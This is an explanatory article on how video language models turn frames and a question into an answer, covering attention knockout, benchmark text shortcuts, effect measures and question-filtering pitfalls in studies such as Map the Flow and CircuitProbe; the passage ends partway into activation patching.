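# How video language models form their answers, as shown by attention analyses and other mechanistic interpretability

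## How a video language model turns frames and a question into an answer

A video language model is a language model that takes encoded video frames and text as input and answers in text. Shown a clip of someone putting on a jacket and asked what is happening, it might reply "Wear jacket". *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (Gou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the design that most current models share. A vision encoder turns the frames into vectors, a projection layer converts those vectors into a format the language model can take as input, and the language model processes them along with the words of the question.

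Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes, step by step. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. For a video language model, that means finding the layers where information from the frames reaches the words, and the point where the answer becomes fixed.

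The jacket example comes from TVBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about events in time. *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) uses it to illustrate a task on opposite actions. The question is "What is the action being performed in the video?" and the options are "Wear jacket" and "Take off jacket". This is a good question to trace through a model because a single frame rarely shows which answer is right. A person with one arm in a sleeve could be doing either.

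### From frames to video tokens

A ten-second clip at 25 frames a second has 250 frames, but the model receives only a few of them. *Map the Flow* mainly studies LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT, which Kim and colleagues made by further training an open image model of about 7 billion parameters on video data. This model receives eight evenly spaced frames. If the movement needed to answer the question falls between two sampled frames, no later step can recover it.

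The pipeline resizes each frame to 336×336 pixels. The vision encoder, an image network of the CLIP family, divides the frame into a grid of 24×24 patches and produces one vector per patch. The projector, a small neural network, then converts each vector to the same number of dimensions as the language model's word vectors. A pooling step averages neighbouring vectors to shrink the grid to 12×12. Each frame yields 144 video tokens, each covering a square of 28×28 pixels, so eight frames yield 1,152 tokens.

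A video token has the same shape as the vector for a word, but it need not match any word. *CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main obstacle to tracing an answer back to particular evidence in the video, because the tokens can't be read directly.

The encoder in this model processes each frame separately, so the eight groups of 144 tokens reach the language model without having been compared. If one frame shows bare arms and another shows a jacket half on, only the language model can relate the two. Some other models already mix frames in the encoder, which complicates the analysis.

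Token counts vary a good deal between set-ups. For LLaVA-OneVision, *Mobile-VideoGPT* (2025) counts 32 frames of 196 tokens, or 6,272 tokens, and *Tango* (2026) uses the same numbers. The figures for LLaVA-Video disagree. Gou and colleagues gave 196 tokens per frame in their 2025 text, but the supplement to the conference version, *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2026), gives 169, and *Tango* gives 182. The last two might describe the same grid, since 169 is 13×13 and 182 is 13×14, which would fit one extra marker per row. When repeating an experiment, it is safer to count the tokens in the running model than to rely on the published figure.

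| Model | Frames | Tokens per frame | Total | Set-up from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT | 8 | 144 | 1,152 | Kim and colleagues |
| Mini-InternVL-4B-Video-FT | 8 | 256 | 2,048 | Kim and colleagues |
| InternVideo2.5 | 32 | 21 (16 of them visual) | 672 | Gou and colleagues |
| LongVA | 32 | 144 | 4,608 | Gou and colleagues |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 32 | 196 | 6,272 | Gou and colleagues |
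| LLaVA-Video | 32 | 169 | 5,408 | Gou and colleagues |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 182 | 11,648 | *Tango* |

### One sequence for video and text

The text takes a shorter route. A tokenizer splits it into words and pieces of words, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each piece. The model then joins everything into one sequence. For the jacket question the order is:

1. fixed system instructions, where the model uses them;
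2. the 1,152 video tokens, frame by frame;
3. the question proper;
4. the options, "(A) Wear jacket" and "(B) Take off jacket";
5. a short cue such as "Answer:".

The question tokens are the tokens from the start of the question itself onwards, and the option tokens are those of the two options. The last token is the final position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. Gou and colleagues report that the text usually has fewer than 100 tokens, which is fewer than LLaVA-OneVision uses for a single video frame.

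### What happens in a layer

The sequence now passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT. Each layer has the same structure, with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

Attention works with three vectors per position, which the layer computes from the position's current vector by multiplying it with three learned matrices. They are the query, the key and the value. The query of one position and the key of another together give a score, and the score determines how much of the other position's value flows in. For the whole sequence at once:

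$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V,\qquad M_{ij}=-\infty\ \text{for every } j>i,\ \text{and zero elsewhere}$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights between zero and one that add up to one. $M$ is the causal mask. A score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of exactly zero, so position $i$ takes in nothing from any position after it. To say that one token "attends to" another means only that the weight between them is above zero. (Attention knockout, the main tool of the video studies, consists of writing more $-\infty$ entries into this mask.)

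A layer runs several such units, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A token may draw mostly on its neighbours through one head and on a token a thousand positions back through another.

The feed-forward part is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately, with the same weights everywhere.

Neither part overwrites the vector it started from. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage and colleagues call the running sum at a position the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation, which also works on each position separately, one layer does this to the vector $x_i$ at position $i$:

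$$y_i = x_i+\sum_{h} W_O^{h}\sum_{j\le i} A^{h}_{ij}\,W_V^{h}x_j,\qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = y_i+\mathrm{FFN}(y_i)$$

Here $A^{h}_{ij}$ is the attention weight of head $h$, $W_V^{h}$ is the matrix that produces its values, and $W_O^{h}$ is the matrix that writes the result back into the stream. The index $j$ stands for another position and appears only in the attention sum. All other terms involve only position $i$, so attention is the only place in the language model where positions exchange information.

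A video language model would be close to useless without attention. Elhage and colleagues analyze the extreme case, a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one (for example, "Obama" after "Barack"). A video language model without attention would likewise have to begin its reply from "Answer:" alone, so it would give the same reply to every clip.

Because each layer adds to a stream, whatever it writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If the token "Wear" picks up information from the video in layer 12, it can still carry that information in layer 25 without having attended to the video since. So if cutting the connection in layer 25 has no effect, that shows only that the model no longer needs the connection there. The model may still be using information from the video that it picked up in earlier layers.

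Elhage and colleagues derived their detailed results from toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward part, and they report much less success in understanding feed-forward layers. Their more general account of which parts of a model can move information, and where that information can be held afterwards, still applies to a model with 32 layers.

### What the order of the tokens rules out

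The video comes before the question, and the mask lets information flow only forwards, so the question cannot affect the video tokens. If the model receives the same eight frames with the jacket question and then with a question about the colour of the wall, the 1,152 video tokens will have the same vectors in every layer. The system instructions come before the video and can affect its tokens, but they are the same for every question. So a mention of a jacket in an answer option cannot change how the model processes the video tokens that show the sleeves. The model can select the visual information relevant to the question only at the text positions, which attend back to the video.

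The same rule applies between frames, so tokens of the fifth frame can attend to those of the first four, but not the reverse. If the model compares the bare arms at the start with the jacket at the end, the result must be stored in the tokens of the later frame or of the text.

It also makes the two options unequal. The tokens of "Take off jacket", the second option, can attend to those of "Wear jacket", but not the reverse. Only positions after both options, including the last token, can attend to the full list.

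Even with these limits, Kim and colleagues count 25.7 million permitted pairs of positions across all layers of LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT. With 32 layers, that implies a sequence of about 1,270 positions, in which about 72 percent of the pairs join video tokens from different frames. This share grows with longer inputs. Gou and colleagues estimate that, with 32 frames, attention between frames takes 31 times as much computation as attention within frames.

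### The answer

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last token by an output matrix to get a score for every entry in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the most probable entry becomes the first token of the answer. Kim and colleagues measure the probability of the answer's first token.

A multiple-choice prompt contains the right answer. The model has to favour "Wear jacket" over "Take off jacket", and the last token can attend to the words of both options. An open-ended prompt lists no options, so the model has to produce "wear" or "putting on" itself. Kim and colleagues made some TVBench questions open-ended by removing the options and supplying the start of a sentence, such as "The gray cube moves to the", which keeps the number of plausible next words small. Zhang and colleagues also use open-ended questions, along with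 yes/no questions that they call "close-ended". The yes/no questions restrict the possible replies, as multiple choice does, but don't list candidate descriptions.

When a question lists answer options, information from the video may first gather at the option tokens before moving on. Open-ended questions have no option tokens, so the information has to take a different route, and a finding from one format may not hold for the other.

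For longer answers, the model appends each token it produces to the sequence and predicts the next one from the new final position. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the reply begins "A boy swings a bat and runs to the bases". When the model produces "runs", it can attend to "swings" as well as to the frames. Most of the experiments avoid this complication by covering only the first pass over the prompt, known as the prefill stage.

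### Why accuracy scores do not settle the matter

A model that picks "Wear jacket" is marked correct whether it compared the frames, relied on something in the background, or guessed, and with two options a guess is right half the time. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (Lee, 2026) audits twenty video models with between 2 and 78 billion parameters and questions the common habit of treating benchmark accuracy as evidence of visual understanding. Researchers analyze a model's internals for a different purpose, to find which connections carried the evidence to the answer and in which layers.

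Three studies have done most of this work for video:

- *Map the Flow*, which Kim and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, describes a sequence in which frames exchange information in the early-to-middle layers, the text takes it up in the middle layers, and the answer forms in the middle-to-late layers.
- Gou and colleagues, whose study appeared at the CVPR conference in June 2026, blocked different kinds of attention and concluded that the models extract video information mainly in their earlier layers, chiefly through text tokens attending to video tokens.
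- In *CircuitProbe*, which dates from 2025 and which they revised in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues replaced the video tokens that cover a key object, looked for the layers in which those same tokens, left in place, come to resemble words, and then strengthened selected attention heads to see whether answers about time improved.

Kim and colleagues hold that the models rely heavily on attention between frames, but Gou and colleagues found that blocking it in every layer reduced accuracy only slightly.

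## Choosing the questions and the measure of effect

Gou and colleagues tested their models on different questions from Kim and colleagues, which may explain part of their disagreement about attention between frames. Blocking a connection changes only the answers that depended on it. If a model can pick "Wear jacket" from the wording of the options, blocking its access to the video won't change its answer. If a single frame is enough, blocking attention between frames won't change the answer either, even if the model relies on that attention for other questions. Kim and colleagues found that the effect varied by question type even for one model on one benchmark, Video-MME, which is broad and includes videos of up to an hour. Blocking attention between frames clearly lowered the probability of the answer for questions about actions, but had a much smaller average effect for questions about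 spatial layout.

### What the models can answer without the video

Gou and colleagues blocked all attention from text tokens to video tokens in every layer, so any remaining correct answers came from the text or from luck. The models still reached 48 to 70 percent of their normal scores. The lowest figure was for LLaVA-Video on EgoSchema, a set of three-minute first-person videos, and the highest was for LongVA on Video-MME.

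These shares overstate what the text gives away, because they include guessing. LLaVA-Video normally scores 58.4 percent on EgoSchema, so 48 percent of that is an accuracy of about 28 percent. EgoSchema has five options per question, which puts chance at 20 percent. A fairer figure is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

$$\frac{a_{\text{cut}}-c}{a_{\text{full}}-c}=\frac{28-20}{58.4-20}\approx 0.21$$

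Here $a_{\text{full}}$ and $a_{\text{cut}}$ are the accuracies before and after the cut, and $c$ is chance accuracy. Without the video, LLaVA-Video keeps about a fifth of its above-chance accuracy, not the half given by the raw ratio. The 70 percent for LongVA needs the same correction. Video-MME questions have four answer options, so a model that normally scores 50 percent would keep half of its score by guessing.

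On some test sets, models can answer many questions without the full video. MVBench has 20 tasks with 200 questions each, and random guessing would score 27.3 percent. The paper that introduced it, *MVBench* (2023), reported that a model shown blank videos scored 34.7 percent. In *Lost in Time* (2024), Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 38.2 percent from the text alone and 48.5 percent with one random frame, compared with 60.5 percent with the video. Putting the frames in random order lowered the score of Tarsier-34B, one of the strongest video models they tested, by only 6.4 points.

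They traced the text shortcuts to how the questions were made. A language model wrote many of the wrong options, and some were impossible ("remove something into something") or never correct ("not sure"). In the counting task, "3" was the right answer to 90 of the 200 questions. Without the video, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "3" 88 times and scored 44.0 percent, close to the 46.5 percent that Tarsier-34B reached with the video. Other questions came from television series, so a model that had memorized the characters' names could answer them without the video.

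Cores and colleagues built TVBench to close these routes. Its 2,654 questions cover ten tasks and use fixed templates, with wrong options that are plausible for the clip. For example, if the scene changes from a bedroom to a street, the wrong option is a change from a street to a bedroom. The best text-only model scored 34.7 percent, compared with an average chance level of 33.3 percent. The effect is clearest for questions like the jacket one. In MVBench's version of the opposite-actions task, where chance is 33.3 percent, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 85.5 percent from text alone, more than it scored with the video. In TVBench's version, where chance is 50 percent, it scored 54.7 percent.

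TVBench still allows shortcuts in at least one of the five tasks that Kim and colleagues use. Action Sequence asks what a person did first, and chance is 50 percent. With a single random frame, GPT-4o scored 62.1 percent and Tarsier-34B scored 61.0, so some questions can be answered correctly without comparing frames. These baselines come from 2024 models. A stronger language model may find regularities that they missed, so anyone who runs TVBench on a newer model should also measure that model's text-only and single-frame scores.

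Kim and colleagues also use TOMATO, a set of expert-written questions about how events develop across frames. Their four models score between 27.2 and 32.2 percent on it. The paper doesn't give a chance level, and with scores this low readers need one to judge how much above-chance performance there is to explain.

### Newer evidence on shortcuts

Ok and Lee (2025), in *TempCore*, tested eight models of up to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks, including MVBench, EgoSchema and Video-MME. They first replaced all frames with a plain grey image and classed a question as trivial if at least half of the models still answered it correctly. For the remaining questions, they used an image-text encoder to score how well each frame matched the question and the correct answer. They then tested the models on the 32 best-matching frames and on the 32 worst-matching frames. They classed a question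 as sensitive to the choice of frames if the number of models answering correctly differed by at least two between the two sets.

By this test, about a third of MVBench questions are trivial, and only 5.5 percent both need the video and are sensitive to the choice of frames. The share that meets both conditions is 19.2 percent for EgoSchema and 25.6 percent for Video-MME.

If eight models guess independently among four options, at least four will be right on about 11 percent of questions, so some questions count as "trivial" only because of lucky guesses. The low figure for MVBench partly reflects its short clips. In a ten-second clip, the best and the worst 32 frames both cover every second, because Ok and Lee spread their selections over time. The jacket question could therefore appear insensitive to frame choice, even though the model has to follow a movement to answer it. Ok and Lee caution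 that their test doesn't measure temporal reasoning and can miss questions about order or changes of state.

| Test set | Chance | Best text-only score found by Cores and colleagues | Trivial questions according to Ok and Lee | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVBench | 33.3% on average; 50% or 25% in the five tasks analyzed | 34.7% | – | Kim and colleagues |
| TOMATO | not given by Kim and colleagues | – | – | Kim and colleagues |
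| MVBench | 27.3% on average | 38.2% | 33.4% | Gou and colleagues |
| EgoSchema | 20% | – | 20.2% | Gou and colleagues |
| Video-MME | 25% | – | 31.3% | Gou and colleagues; Kim and colleagues for an extra check |
| Filtered STAR | 50% for yes/no questions; no fixed level for open-ended ones | – | – | Zhang and colleagues |

Cores and colleagues found that even without answer options, models often guess the answer from the question alone, for example that a person wears a watch on the left hand. Open-ended answers also need a judge, and the score can depend on which judge is used. When Llama 3 answered one set of open-ended questions without the video, GPT-3.5 marked 29.1 percent of its answers as correct, while a second copy of Llama 3 marked 51.9 percent as correct. Kim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both avoid the need for a judge by supplying the start of the answer.

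### Two measures of effect

Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's answer is correct. Relative probability change, the main measure in Kim and colleagues' analysis, follows the answer that the untouched model gave:

$$\text{change}=\frac{p_{\text{knockout}}-p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}}\times 100$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of that answer's first token before the intervention, and $p_{\text{knockout}}$ is the probability of the same token afterwards.

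Suppose the model gives "Wear jacket" a probability of 0.80, and blocking some attention lowers this to 0.60. The change is (0.60 − 0.80)/0.80, or −25 percent. "Take off jacket" can now have at most 0.40, so the model still answers "Wear jacket". If this happened on every question, the average change would be −25 percent, but accuracy would stay the same.

How far a probability must fall before the answer flips depends on where it started. With two options that share all the probability, the answer flips below 0.50, which is a drop of 37.5 percent from 0.80 but only 9 percent from 0.55. With four options, the probability can drop almost 69 percent from 0.80 without the answer flipping, if the other three share the remainder equally. An average change of −25 percent over many questions is therefore not enough to tell how many answers changed. Kim and colleagues count a range of layers as important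 if blocking it lowers the probability by more than 5 percent on average, for example from 0.80 to below 0.76.

The measure also understates effects on very confident answers. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.95 is a change of only −4 percent, although the odds in favour of the answer drop from 99:1 to 19:1. The first tokens of the options are also worth checking, because the measure can't separate answers that begin with the same token. In TVBench's task on moving objects, two of the options are "Down and to the right" and "Down and to the left", which both begin with "Down" if the model replies in words rather than with a letter.

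Accuracy is easier to interpret than a change in probability, but coarser. Gou and colleagues used the public part of EgoSchema, which has 500 questions, so each question is worth 0.2 percentage points. The standard error of a score near 58 percent is about 2.2 points. This noise can easily hide small effects in single layers, which would still show up as changes in probability.

This may explain why some effects look larger in Kim and colleagues' curves than in Gou and colleagues' scores. It can't explain the whole disagreement, because Kim and colleagues also report accuracy, which fell by at least 18 points when they blocked attention between frames in the first half of the layers. But they measured that drop on a selected set of questions.

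### Keeping only the questions the model gets right

Kim and colleagues restrict their main analysis to questions that the unmodified model answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues do the same when they shuffle or reverse the frames. Gou and colleagues instead score whole test sets.

Restricting the analysis to questions the model answered correctly makes a fall in the probability of its answer easier to interpret, because the fall always means that the correct option became less probable. If the model picked the wrong option, a fall might instead mean that the intervention had removed a misleading signal. Kim and colleagues also say that the filter eliminates noise from random guesses, but it keeps guesses that happened to be right.

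A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many correct answers might be lucky. Suppose a video language model reliably answers a share $k$ of the questions and picks evenly at random on the rest, so that its accuracy is $a=k+(1-k)c$, where $c$ is chance accuracy. LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT scores 51.5 percent on TVBench, where chance is 33.3 percent. This gives $k\approx 0.27$, so about 24 of every 51.5 correct answers, or 47 percent, would be lucky. The real share in Kim and colleagues' subset may be quite different, since the subset covers only five of the ten tasks and models rarely pick evenly among the options. Still, the share is too large to ignore. If a lucky answer came from a preference for the first option, it will survive any cut to the video connections and make those connections look less important than they are.

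The subset also limits how far accuracy can fall. Accuracy starts at 100 percent by construction, and a model reduced to guessing would score 50 percent with two options and 25 percent with four, so the largest drop to expect is 50 points with two options and 75 with four. When Kim and colleagues blocked attention between frames, accuracy fell by 24.1 points on the two-option jacket task and by 44.8 points on the four-option task about moving objects. These drops are 48 and 60 percent of the largest expected drops, so the two effects are closer in size than they appear in points, where the second is nearly twice the first.

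A model can fall further than this if something pushes it towards the wrong option. Cores and colleagues reversed videos, so that putting on a jacket looks like taking it off. Tarsier-34B's accuracy on TVBench's opposite-actions task fell from 84.4 to 19.1 percent, well below the chance level of 50. A score that far below chance is evidence that the model uses the video, including the order of its frames.

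A subtler problem is that accuracy on this subset can only go down. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an intervention turns 60 correct answers into wrong ones and 60 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy on the full set stays at 60 percent, but accuracy on the correct-only subset falls from 100 to 90 percent because the subset excludes the 60 gains. Such gains do occur. Gou and colleagues found that LongVA improved on EgoSchema when they blocked certain layers. A modest drop on the subset could therefore come from any disturbance of the model, and it means little without the full-set score or a control that blocks an equal number of randomly chosen connections.

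Keeping only correctly answered questions also makes models harder to compare, because each model has a different subset, and a weaker model's subset will usually contain more lucky guesses. If an intervention affects one model less than another, the reason may be which questions each model got right. Using only the questions that both models answer correctly removes this difference, but not the lucky guesses.

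### When the filter builds in the result

Zhang and colleagues select more strictly. They start from two kinds of question in STAR, a benchmark of everyday situations. One kind is about which object a person interacts with, and the other about the order of events. They then apply three rules:

1. The answer must require information from across the video, so they drop questions that a single frame or common sense can settle.
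2. The chosen frames must clearly show the object or action.
3. The model must answer correctly on the original video and fail once the critical object is masked.

The first rule addresses the shortcuts that affect MVBench, but the choice of questions can reintroduce them. The yes/no version asks whether an object appears in the video, which a model can answer from one clear frame. A change from "Yes" to "No" counts as an effect, so the expected answer is always "Yes". A model that always said "Yes" would answer every question correctly, and an intervention that made it more inclined to say "Yes" would go undetected.

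The third rule matters more for the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues find that accuracy falls far more when they replace the video tokens that cover the object than when they replace random tokens. But they had already discarded every question the model could answer without the object. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly but gets 300 of them wrong when the object is masked. If the researchers keep only those 300, replacing the object's tokens should reduce accuracy by close to 100 percent. On the original 1,000 questions, the drop would be nearer 30 percent.

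The third rule doesn't require that replacing random tokens have little effect, so the small effect observed is a real finding. The rule also doesn't determine how many of the tokens around the object matter. But it largely fixed the size of the drop for object tokens in advance, so that drop can't show how often video language models depend on the key object's tokens. To estimate that, researchers would have to run the same replacement on questions chosen without the rule, or at least report how many questions it removed.

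## Blocking attention between groups of tokens

Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen tokens to test which connections inside a model its answer depends on. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to study how text models recall facts, such as completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, a few layers at a time. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older text models, blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, mostly in earlier layers. The researchers concluded that the final position picks up the relation ("is owned by") first and the subject later.

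Zhang, Yadav and colleagues applied the method to models that answer questions about images (*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*). They also blocked connections between the image and the question, and Kim and colleagues followed their protocol for video.

### The procedure

A knockout experiment has six steps:

1. Run the untouched model and record its answer and the probability of that answer.
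2. Choose a source group, whose information might matter, and a target group, which will lose access to it.
3. Choose the layers.
4. In those layers, set the mask entry $M_{ts}$ to $-\infty$ for every target token $t$ and source token $s$, in all heads.
5. Rerun the model on the same prompt and read off the new probability of the original answer.
6. Repeat for all questions and average the changes.

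To test whether information flows directly from the video to the option "Wear jacket", the source group is the 1,152 video tokens and the target group is the option's tokens. To test whether information flows between frames, each frame's tokens are the targets and the tokens of all earlier frames are the sources. With eight frames of 144 tokens each, this blocks about 581,000 source-target pairs in every layer.

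Geva and colleagues use "source" for the position that attends, while this report and the image and video studies use it for the position attended to. Kim and colleagues write the blocked entry as $(s,t)$ instead of $(t,s)$, as do Zhang, Yadav and colleagues. In a mask whose rows stand for the attending positions, $(s,t)$ is already $-\infty$ whenever the source comes first, so following the formula literally would change nothing. Both studies found large effects, so their code presumably blocks the right entries.

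### Blocking one source strengthens the others

Suppose that in one head, the token "Wear" gives a weight of 0.5 to a video token showing a sleeve, 0.3 to the word "action" and 0.2 to itself. Blocking the video token sets its weight to zero. The softmax still makes the weights add up to one, so the other two grow to 0.6 and 0.4. In general, if the blocked sources held a total weight of $b$, every remaining weight becomes

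$$A'_{tj}=\frac{A_{tj}}{1-b}$$

The block therefore removes one source and increases the weights on the others. If the video tokens received 0.98 of a token's attention in some head, blocking them would multiply the weights on the remaining tokens by 50.

The effect on the head's output is easy to work out. Let $\bar v_S$ be the weighted average of the value vectors at the blocked positions and $\bar v_R$ the weighted average at the remaining ones. Before the block, the head sums up $b\,\bar v_S+(1-b)\,\bar v_R$. Afterwards it has only $\bar v_R$, so the change is

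$$b\,(\bar v_R-\bar v_S)$$

Blocking attention to a group of tokens affects the model's output only if those tokens received substantial attention and carried information that the remaining tokens didn't. For example, blocking either of two similar neighbouring frames may have almost no effect, even if each receives a lot of attention.

Geva and colleagues mention a related method that avoids the amplification by setting the value vectors to zero and leaving the weights unchanged. In the example, "action" and "Wear" would keep their weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Geva and colleagues regard the two methods as equivalent in what they block, but the outputs differ because zeroing the values reduces the head's total output instead of redistributing it. A result that holds under both methods is unlikely to come from renormalisation.

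Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the first position in the prompt often lowers the probability of the answer substantially, whichever word is there. When they left that position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent, and the drop from blocking the other words in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J shrank from about 20 percent to under 5 percent. In a video prompt that begins with system instructions, blocking the video leaves the first position open. If the video comes first, the experiment is worth repeating with that position open.

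### Which layers to block

Kim and colleagues mostly block attention in a sliding window of nine layers and plot the effect at the window's centre. Gou and colleagues use windows of four layers and plot the effect at the last one. An effect plotted at layer 16 therefore comes from blocking layers 12 to 20 in Kim and colleagues' curves, and layers 13 to 16 in Gou and colleagues'.

Gou and colleagues also use two broader schedules. One lets the text attend to the video only in the first 1, 3, 5 or more layers, and the other blocks a connection in all layers. They treat the text as a single target group, so they block video information to the question, the options and the last token together. Kim and colleagues block these separately, so they can test which part of the text the information passes through.

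| Schedule | What a large drop means | What a small drop leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The answer needs the connection somewhere in these layers | The information may cross before or after the window |
| Everything beyond a cutoff | The open layers don't supply enough on their own | Little about the later layers, but it doesn't show which of the open ones did the work |
| All layers | The answer depends on the connection | Another connection may do the same job |

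The cutoff schedule shows the layer after which a connection is no longer necessary, and the sliding window shows the layers where it is hardest to replace. These layers can differ. If the text tokens could get the information about the jacket equally well in layers 5 to 10 or in layers 15 to 20, no narrow window would show a drop, even though blocking the connection in every layer would ruin the answer.

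### How wide the window should be

Kim and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9 and 13 layers. Blocking one layer at a time had almost no effect, while the three wider windows all produced clear drops. Their explanation is that information gets around a narrow block through the residual stream. A token can also pick up what it missed from the same source one layer later. Geva and colleagues tried six widths from 1 to 21 and found the same two stages at each, except that blocking the words other than the subject in a single layer of GPT-2 had little effect. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues report similar trends for other widths.

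Wide windows make it harder to tell which layers matter. If layer 12 alone carried the information, every nine-layer window centred between layers 8 and 16 would include it, so the curve would show a trough nine layers wide. The single-layer test makes that case unlikely in the video models, but a broad trough still doesn't mean that all the layers under it are involved. Moving the window by one layer drops one layer and adds another, so the edges of the trough give a better idea of which layers matter than its width does. The edges are still only a rough guide, since the effects of different layers don't simply add up.

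Kim and colleagues adopted the width of nine layers from Geva and colleagues, but it covers a larger share of their model. Geva and colleagues used nine layers for GPT-2, which has 48, and five for GPT-J, which has 28, or 18 to 19 percent of the depth. Nine layers are 28 percent of LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT, and a proportional window would have about six. Gou and colleagues' four layers are only about 14 percent of LLaVA-Video, which makes their windows easier to bypass. These differences in width could account for some of the difference between the two sets of curves. They can't explain why Gou and colleagues saw so little effect from blocking attention between frames in every layer, because window width doesn't matter when every layer is blocked.

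Drops also grow with window width because, as Geva and colleagues point out, a wider block keeps the model from relating the words of the prompt to each other properly. The narrowest window that gives a clear and stable effect is therefore a better choice than the one that gives the largest drop.

### Leakage and compensation

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that knockout doesn't account for "information leakage" in the layers before the block. They argue that blocking a range of layers reduces the problem, and that a connection is critical if removing it lowers the probability, whether or not information leaked earlier. This argument supports their interpretation of the drops they found, but it doesn't help interpret a flat curve, where blocking leaves the probability largely unchanged.

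To check for leakage between frames, Kim and colleagues blocked attention between them in layer 1, then in layers 1 and 2, and so on up to all 32 layers. They then did the same from the last layer backwards. Accuracy fell significantly only as the block extended into the early-to-middle layers. Blocking just the second half of the layers lowered accuracy by between 0.5 and 1.7 points across the five tasks.

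The forward half of this check is especially useful because the order of the tokens prevents information from moving between frames indirectly. Video tokens come before the question and can't attend to it, so information can't pass from frame 2 to the text and back to frame 5. Blocking attention between frames from layer 1 to layer 16 therefore prevents the video tokens of different frames from exchanging any information in those layers.

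Late exchange between frames evidently can't compensate for the loss of early exchange, at least in this model. In the same experiment, video tokens blocked from exchanging information in layers 1 to 16 could still do so in the remaining 16 layers, but accuracy dropped by 18 points or more. Extending the block to later layers made no significant difference.

Even when attention between frames is blocked at every layer, a question token could still attend to frame 2 and frame 5 and compare them itself. One test for this is to block the frame-to-frame and question-to-frame connections separately, then together. If one block lowers accuracy by 5 points and the other by 10, but both together lower it by 50, each connection was compensating for the loss of the other, and neither single result shows how much the model depends on the comparison.

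### When the block itself does damage

Text tokens could always attend to the video during training, so a knockout may also produce vectors unlike any that the later layers were trained on. That alone might change the answer.

Two comparisons by Kim and colleagues suggest that the mask's unfamiliarity isn't the main cause of their results. They also blocked attention between frames in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the image model from which they made their video model. This had little effect on most tasks, so removing these connections isn't harmful in itself. They then removed 58 percent of all attention connections from the video model, choosing ones that their earlier results had indicated were unimportant. Its score on TVBench fell from 51.5 to 51.2 percent, compared with 40.1 percent when they removed the same number at random. A model can evidently work with an unfamiliar mask, and its performance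 depends more on which connections are removed than on how many.

A random control for blocking a single connection should block pairs of the same token types in the same layers, since pairs drawn at random from the whole prompt will mostly join two video tokens.

Side effects of the block may still account for some of the smaller changes. Kim and colleagues sometimes saw the probability of the correct answer rise when they stopped the last token from attending to the question in the final layers. They suggest that the model has already settled on an answer by then, and that the connection mainly amplifies all the options, including the wrong ones. That explanation doesn't fit VideoLLaMA3-7B, another of their models, where blocks in the first 15 layers raised the probability by 1.9 to 3.7 percent on the jacket task. Renormalisation or some other disturbance might be responsible. If a block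 can raise the probability by 3.7 percent for no clear reason, a fall of that size might also mean little, and Kim and colleagues' threshold of 5 percent is only slightly higher.

### Groups of very different size

Blocking different kinds of attention in a video prompt can remove very different numbers of token pairs. With 32 frames of 196 tokens and 100 text tokens, blocking attention between frames removes about 19 million pairs per layer, blocking the text from the video removes about 0.63 million, and blocking attention within frames removes about 0.61 million. Gou and colleagues found that the text's access to the video mattered most, even though blocking attention between frames removes about 30 times as many pairs. Blocking attention within frames removes nearly as many pairs as blocking the text from the video, so the number of pairs can't explain the large difference they found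 between those two.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues had a similar problem when they split an image's patches into those that show the object in question and all the others, because the second group is usually larger. But they found that the other patches mattered most in the lower layers and the object's patches mattered most in the higher layers. Each group is the same size in every layer, so size can't explain this change.

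The number of blocked pairs is a crude measure because the change in a head's output depends on the total attention weight $b$ that the blocked tokens held. A thousand tokens that each receive little attention may together hold less weight than one that receives a lot. Reporting $b$ next to the drop in probability would make connections easier to compare.

### Swapping states instead of blocking attention

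Activation patching gets around some of these problems. Instead of blocking a connection, it runs the model on two inputs and copies part of the internal state from one run into the other. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the usual definition:

$$\text{effect}(\ell)=\mathcal M\left(a_\ell\leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\right)-\mathcal M\left(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\right)$$

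Here $a_\ell$ is the state at a chosen position in layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal M$ is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer. Both terms come from runs on the corrupted input, but for the first term the researcher replaces one state with its counterpart from the clean input.

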